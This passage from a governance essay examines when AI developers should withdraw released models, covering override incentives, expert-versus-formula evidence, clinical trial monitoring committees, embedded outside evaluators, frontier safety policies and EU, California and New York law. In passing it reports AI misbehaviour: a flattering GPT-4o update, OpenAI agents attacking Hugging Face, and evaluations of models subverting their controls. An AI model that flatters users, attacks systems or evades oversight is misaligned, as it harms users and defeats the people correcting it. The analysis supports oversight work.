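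Lohmann's model also predicts that nobody will ever use the override. The central banker sees when the government is about to act and gives way just enough to make dismissal not worthwhile. A release manager might do the same by keeping the new version for most users and reverting only the health conversations, where the fault is worst. That could be a sensible compromise in an emergency, but a manager who fears the executives may also give way on an ordinary day by deciding that a doubtful reading doesn't count. If a company reports no overrides, its criterion may be working or its manager may be giving in early.

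Customers' expectations can also make the price a weaker deterrent. If business customers believe that the developer will pay to override its criterion, and so drop compatibility with the old model, a needless rollback costs 8 units, as in the earlier example. An override is then worth about 6 units to the decider even without a security hole, so the developer overrides, as customers expected. With the same price of 2 units, it would have reverted if customers had expected it to. Fixed exchange rates with an escape clause can fail for a similar reason, because a government's promise becomes harder to keep once traders doubt it.

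### Keeping a release and withdrawing one

In the overrides discussed so far, someone keeps a release that meets the criterion for rollback. A manager can also do the opposite and withdraw a release that has passed every check.

Overriding a criterion to withdraw a new version should be much easier than overriding one to keep it. Commercial pressure usually favours the new version, so a manager who wants to withdraw it is less likely to be acting out of self-interest. The measurements may also have missed something, as they did with the GPT-4o update. A mistaken withdrawal is usually easy to undo, since the company can release the same version again next week, but if a harmful version stays in use, a user who follows its dangerous medical advice may not recover.

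Under the cost rule, a manager's suspicion can justify a rollback even if most such suspicions are wrong. If withdrawing a good release costs 2 and keeping a bad one costs 18, withdrawing on suspicion is worthwhile as long as more than one suspicion in ten is correct. The criterion can therefore let the release manager revert at any time with a short note of the reason, and require board approval only to keep a release that has failed.

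One can object that this makes needless rollbacks too easy, and they also do harm. Engineers who lost an argument before the release could use the note to win it afterwards. The old version may also be more dangerous. If a release closes a security hole and reverting it would do 20 units of harm, more than half of the suspicions have to be correct before withdrawing on suspicion reduces harm overall. Customers also sometimes press for the old version, as they did with GPT-4o.

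These objections support limiting how easily the manager can withdraw a release. The company could require the note to name a suspected harm, so that unpopularity alone doesn't qualify. It could also require a senior security engineer to agree before anyone reverts a release that fixes a safety or security fault. If the suspicion is weak, the manager can pause the rollout instead of reversing it.

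### Whether people override well

The case for discouraging overrides is weaker if the people making them are usually right. Psychologists have studied a related question since the 1950s by comparing experts' predictions with those of a formula. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, such as diagnoses or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts did in 6% to 16%. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

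Many of the studies found little difference. Overall accuracy also counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equal mistakes, which the cost rule does not. The studies also compare a formula with an expert working without it, whereas a release manager has the criterion's result when deciding whether to depart from it. Using both might produce better decisions than the criterion or the manager's judgment alone.

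In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described when it makes sense to override a rule. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. They should ignore the formula, because a broken leg is decisive, other people can check it, and it is so rare that the data behind the formula contain few or no examples. A security hole in the old version has all of these properties, as does a grader that has started marking every answer wrong, but a manager's feeling that users will adapt to the new model has none of them. Meehl worried that experts who are allowed to make such exceptions will make too many.

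Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this at 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and encouraged managers to use the rating without requiring them to follow it. The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds. These differences are large, given that the median worker left after 99 days.

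The 2017 draft of the study covers 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after firms introduced the test. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired, for instance, a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only because they knew something the test had missed. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions did not go with higher productivity either, so the managers weren't trading retention for speed.

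The study was not an experiment. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Managers may also have made exceptions when their green applicants happened to be weak in ways that the data don't show. The researchers tried to account for both possibilities. Managers probably overruled the test too often, but the result doesn't mean that every exception was a mistake.

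AI releases differ from hiring in ways that could favour human judgment. The firm that sold the test could compare applicants' answers with the later performance of many people in the same job. An AI developer may have only ten major releases to learn from, each of a different model. A new kind of failure may also not affect anything the criterion measures, and then the criterion has no advantage over people in detecting it.

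But people also struggle with novel situations. A manager who has seen two bad releases has had little chance to learn what a bad one looks like, and when a harm is rare, they get no quick feedback on their mistakes. The hiring managers had hundreds of decisions to learn from and little obvious reason to prefer weak applicants, yet they still overruled the test too often. A release manager with less experience and more at stake could easily do worse. The evidence therefore supports making it hard to keep a release that has failed a well-measured test. It has little bearing on withdrawing a release because of a harm that nobody measured. The better argument for allowing that is that a mistaken withdrawal does little damage.

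A company can collect its own evidence by recording each override, the reason for it, and a prediction of what will happen. It will learn more from releases it kept, because it can see whether the predicted harm occurs. After a withdrawal, it can't observe whether the harm would have occurred, so the manager can always claim to have prevented it. The company could check some of these claims by running the withdrawn model on old conversations.

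### Data monitoring committees

Medicine already has people whose job is to decide whether a fixed criterion applies to an unexpected case. In many large clinical trials, the sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, appoints a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who have no stake in the result. While the trial continues, the committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing, information that the sponsor and the treating doctors normally don't have.

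The trial's plan sets stopping boundaries before the committee sees any results. A common boundary for benefit is a difference between the groups of at least three standard errors at any look before the last, which limits false alarms from repeated checking. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm. They treat the boundaries as strong guidance, and may let a trial continue after it crosses one if, say, a second outcome contradicts the first. They may also recommend stopping before a boundary is crossed if an unexpected side effect appears. The sponsor makes the final decision, but if it rejected advice to stop, it would have to defend itself to ethics boards and regulators, which is the kind of burden Lohmann attaches to an override.

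The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why independence helps. Doctors were already giving certain drugs to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, and expected them to prevent deaths. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in April 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended withdrawing two of them because 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The measure doctors could see in their own patients had improved while the outcome that mattered got worse. Similarly, users' ratings favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

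A similar committee for model releases would need a written charter and live figures for the old and new versions. It would also need permission to read some of the conversations behind those figures, since a count of flagged answers can't show whether the grader has failed. Its members would have to know enough about the technology to recognise a bad measurement, and hold no equity in the developer. The committee couldn't keep results as secret as a trial does, because the engineers who run a chatbot have to monitor it.

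Speed is the largest practical difference. Trial committees often meet every few months, while a staged rollout may last two weeks. The developer can solve this by making rollback the default, so that the release manager reverts within four hours of the threshold being met unless the committee has agreed to keep the release. A slow committee then delays the new version rather than prolonging users' exposure to a fault. The committee would not have to meet often. With the earlier threshold of 20 failures a day, about 5% of sound releases cause a false alarm during a fortnight, so a company with ten releases a year would need the committee for a false alarm about once every two years.

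### What became of the embedded evaluators

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their companies, and some of these outsiders could serve on such a committee. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". By the end of November both companies had started, on very different terms.

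In October, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluation organisation METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they hide. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

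Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic still chooses them, which experts cited by NDTV consider a threat to their independence. Trial sponsors also choose their committees, so this need not rule out independence, but it makes the right to publish more important.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire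 will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points to a footnote in which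 OpenAI itself concedes that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

The terms include some real protections. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes statements that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, given the approved lists and narrow assignments.

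Even with full employee-like access, these evaluators would not be a monitoring committee for releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access during development because tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's first assessments accordingly cover training and internal use, and METR's work at Anthropic covers risk assessments. Neither company has announced that an evaluator will advise on whether to withdraw a released model. Anthropic also does not give METR access to customer data. That protects privacy, but a committee unable to read customer conversations would have to take the company's word that the grader was broken.

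## What developers' policies and laws say about withdrawing a released model

Since no outside evaluator has a say in withdrawals, a developer's duty to withdraw a released model must come from its own published policy or from the law. These policies mostly cover the decision to release a model. Once a model is in use, executives have wide discretion over it, and California and New York law leaves most of that discretion in place. The European Union can require a developer to withdraw a model, but it has no fixed criterion for when to do so.

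### What the policies promise after release

AI developers began publishing frontier safety policies in 2023, which describe how a company will handle severe risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. These policies mostly don't cover ordinary faults like flattery or degraded answers, so they would not have governed most of the rollbacks since 2025.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 policies. All but those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA include conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight include conditions for halting development. The usual condition is that a dangerous capability has emerged before the company has suitable safeguards. A company could apply this to a model it has already released, for instance if it discovers the capability late, but a promise to halt a planned deployment does not clearly commit the company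 to withdrawing a released model.

Most of the triggers are qualitative. For example, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives "meaningful" help to novices trying to create known threats. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while people are still learning how to assess these risks.

The table covers Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the versions of the other three that METR compared in December 2025.

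| Policy | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Exceptions and amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A judgment that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, with a report every three to six months. Not numerical | No explicit rule for withdrawing a released model. Delays to development and deployment in two situations that depend on competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a separate trust | One of the delays ends if Anthropic loses its lead. The board approves amendments after consulting the trust |
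| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | A High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards. Not numerical | No deployment until safeguards are sufficient. For Critical capabilities, safeguards during development too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group. The board can reverse the decision | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them. Review at least once a year |
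| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A critical capability level, described in words | Monitoring after release may lead to new safeguards and a revised safety argument | An internal governance body | Google DeepMind expects to update the framework over time |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Numerical limits for release. For a shutdown, a judgment that running the system makes a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely | Temporary shutdown until xAI has a more targeted response | xAI | xAI expects to update the framework over time |

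No developer is known to publish a numerical rollback trigger.

xAI's numbers show what one might look like. Its August 2025 framework allows release if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI could run the same tests on the live model every day and withdraw it if it failed. It would then have a metric and a threshold, but would still have to choose a time window and name the person who must act. It might also want a stricter limit, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. And the framework introduces its thresholds as ones that xAI "may utilize", which makes them sound more like options than obligations.

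Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the company's critical threshold if it can't reduce the risk. Both promises are worded more firmly than xAI's policy, but they depend on each company's judgment of what counts as mitigation.

### The rollback rule that Anthropic dropped

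Anthropic used to have an explicit rollback rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of March 2025 covered cases where a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could first approve interim measures, such as using a weaker model for the dangerous subject. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold. It could bring the model back once the safeguards were ready.

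This rule's threshold was not numerical, but the rule specified the action and which model users should get instead. Requiring a replacement below the threshold guarded against restoring a model with the same problem, at least for the capabilities Anthropic was tracking. The GPT-4o rollback, by contrast, restored an older version that was flattering too.

The rule was part of the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. It said it would keep this commitment whatever its competitors did.

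Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with two lists. One list covers what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what other companies do, and the other makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has no explicit clause on withdrawing a released model.

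Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

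This argument is weaker for a rollback, because the developer can keep selling its previous model and continue its research. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its unilateral promise to pause development and kept the rule for released models. The company doesn't discuss that option in its published reasons.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, discusses the worry that other developers will now weaken their own commitments and the case for honesty about the constraints a single company faces. Both points have merit. Customers and governments may rely on a pledge that the company wouldn't keep under pressure, so withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it in a crisis. But other companies copied parts of Anthropic's policy, and legislators in California, New York and the EU drew on such policies when they wrote their laws.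 A retreat by Anthropic gives its competitors a new excuse to weaken their own commitments.

What remains of the pledge depends on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which can automate or greatly accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
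- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall.

Neither promise applies when a less careful competitor is close behind. That is probably the most common situation, and it is when commercial pressure is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that commits it to very little. Even where a promise applies, the company has to judge how far ahead it is, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

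### From fixed tests to arguments

The February revision continued an earlier change. The policy's first version, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Evernote's experience supports the concern about fixed tests, since its original reliability test missed outages its customers were complaining about.

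In 2026 the company also stopped listing the safeguards required at future capability levels, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Staff now assess the risks and benefits in writing, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

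That extra approval makes an override harder, but only slightly if the board is equally keen to keep the model. The policy also requires Anthropic to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously. Roughly once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

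Anthropic can amend its policy fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Amendments can apply to models already in use without a waiting period. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, mostly in minor ways.

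### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated research, does contain a number. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI to make two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic compares this progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

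Anthropic gives an example in which more computing power and better algorithms make training nine times as effective in a year of normal progress. At double that rate, training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed a private version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. On the scale of Anthropic's example, 1.97 would mean about 76 times instead of 81, a difference probably smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of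 the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

Even a numerical threshold can be argued over at length, because the rate of AI progress depends on which benchmarks one chooses and on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic had also changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date METR assessed. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. This made the threshold harder to reach. Four months later Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, so the change doesn't show that the company was trying to avoid reaching it.

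Anthropic told investors on 2 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Zinner points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document about Claude Mythos 5.2 dated a day earlier, that model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

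Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements lag behind the research. A company that waits for benchmark results to prove that progress has doubled will already have done the work that the threshold was supposed to govern. But outsiders cannot check some of the forecasts, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing them.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to withdraw anything. It requires plans for better security, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and more thorough tests of how its models behave. An outside organisation must also review any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. The threshold can also trigger the two promises to delay, depending on the facts about competitors. In the terms used for the chatbot criterion, the threshold usually informs decisions rather than determining them.

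At the end of November, Anthropic adopted a firmer numerical rule for a related problem. Scripps News reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. People outside the release team can easily check whether 14 days have passed. But the rule applies to research inside the company, and a customer could be using a faulty model throughout the wait.

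### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

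A reasonable argument for such a clause is that withdrawing a model does less good if people who want to misuse it can switch to another. If half of the 18 units of harm from a bad release would happen anyway because the users responsible would go to a competitor, a rollback prevents only 9 units. As calculated earlier, this raises the threshold only from 15 failures a day to 16. The argument also applies only to harm that users would seek out elsewhere. Someone hurt by one chatbot's bad medical advice might have received good advice from another.

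The last of OpenAI's conditions, that it stay more protective than the other developer, limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both followed this clause, they couldn't keep taking turns lowering their safeguards, because they can't each be more protective than the other. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum for everyone else. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

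OpenAI's clause lets the company relax a requirement after a competitor's release, as long as it says so publicly. Anthropic accepts no general duty to delay and promises to do so only if its competitors are far behind or careful enough. Outsiders would more easily notice OpenAI using its exception than Anthropic deciding that neither of its conditions applied. That makes OpenAI's approach preferable, although the company still decides for itself whether the overall risk has meaningfully increased.

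In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities. It began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The announcement described changes to how OpenAI trains and tests models but included no new terms for withdrawing a model from customers.

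### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined what the 12 companies had committed to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The study dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's later rewrite of its framework.

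Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have scored much higher by adopting other companies' practices.

The most relevant criteria for rollbacks concern key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model is, and key control indicators, which measure how well its safeguards work. A framework should pair them, so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. For example, a company might decide that if a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge, its filters must stop 99% of dangerous requests. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment.

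Such a pair could serve as a rollback criterion. The danger of a released model may not change, but people find new ways around its filters. For example, if regular tests showed that the filters were stopping only 90% of dangerous requests, the company would have to restore them to 99% within a fixed time or withdraw the model. This would be more practical than a threshold based on the model's abilities alone, because a company can test its filters every day.

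The companies fell far short of this. Their median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that includes these indicators. A company that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%, the lowest such result in the study's four parts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing AI risk may still be immature. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them.

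In governance, by contrast, the companies' best practices combined would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a senior risk officer or carry out an internal audit, and a company doesn't need better science to name the person who must withdraw a model. Yet seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail.

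These scores, including Anthropic's 34%, measure what companies wrote down, not how safe they are. A company may act carefully despite a poor document or ignore a good one. The researchers acknowledge that they checked more for the presence of commitments than for their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. The study is better evidence that outsiders can rarely predict from these documents what a company will do. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common just where the documents dealt with costly actions, such as pausing development.

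### The European Union's power to order a withdrawal

The EU AI Act gives public officials the clearest power over a released model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request under Article 93 that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

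In EU product law, withdrawing a product generally means stopping further supply, while recalling it also covers copies that customers already have. The difference matters little for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can end access for new and existing customers at once, but it matters much more for a model whose weights customers have downloaded.

Article 93 lets the Commission act where it is "necessary and appropriate", but it is not a rollback criterion because it sets no number of incidents or level of risk that would trigger action. The Commission can first hold a structured discussion with the provider, and it can accept the provider's promises of better safeguards and make them binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. This discretion lets officials deal with harms that nobody foresaw, but the process could easily take longer than a two-week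 rollout. The law also doesn't require the provider to offer an older model in place of the one it withdraws, so the provider decides whether its customers get the previous version or nothing.

A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

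The code comes closer to requiring criteria in advance. According to METR's comparison, signatories must define measurable risk levels based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable or soon will be, they must act before going further, and the code's listed measures include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

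Even so, each company chooses its own risk levels and the appropriate responses. A company could set its highest level so high that no plausible result from its current model would reach it. The AI Office receives the frameworks and can object, so these choices have the kind of informed audience that Lohmann considers necessary for a commitment to hold. How well this works will depend on how closely officials read the frameworks and whether they are willing to challenge a popular product.

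### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify models with catastrophic potential. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't authorize the state to order a developer to withdraw a model.

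Keeping a promise made in a published framework is no longer entirely voluntary. If a company wrote that it would withdraw a model when its filters stopped fewer than 99% of dangerous requests, but kept the model available when they stopped only 95%, California's attorney general could sue. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

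SB 53 could thus make developers' frameworks vaguer, because a company that publishes an exact threshold can be caught breaking it. It is almost impossible to show that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate measures." A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is significant. The law lets a developer do this even while a release is in trouble, whereas the chatbot criterion would not.

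The fine under SB 53 is also small. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest could earn more in a day than the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and private lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents, and the law may strengthen both by putting the company's promises on record.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard to a developer that kept a dangerous model in use, though people would have argued about what was unreasonable. The state later amended the law to follow California's approach, in which developers publish a framework and report incidents. Under the amended law, developers will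 have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the developer chooses its own thresholds and decides whether to withdraw a model.

The differences between the three laws come down to who can make the final decision and what the developer still controls:

| Law | Can officials require a withdrawal? | What the developer decides |
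|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, where the Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Its risk levels, its first response, and which model replaces a withdrawn one |
| California's SB 53 | No | Its thresholds, how precisely to state them, and whether to withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Its thresholds and whether to withdraw a model |

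The US government has already forced one withdrawal, that of Fable 5, but it used export controls, which were not designed for faulty software.

Some developers now want governments to have more direct power to stop a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to slow AI development enough to manage its risks, but that stopping it altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes legislation on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and the overall pace of development. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of any model that fails safety requirements, because he considers voluntary commitments insufficient.

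A common rule would resolve Anthropic's main objection to unilateral commitments, since a developer that withdrew a model would know that its competitors had to meet the same requirement. It would also benefit Anthropic commercially if Anthropic already met the requirements and its competitors didn't. Legislators would still have to write the requirements, and if they used vague words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", regulators would have the same arguments with the company's lawyers over each model that executives have now.
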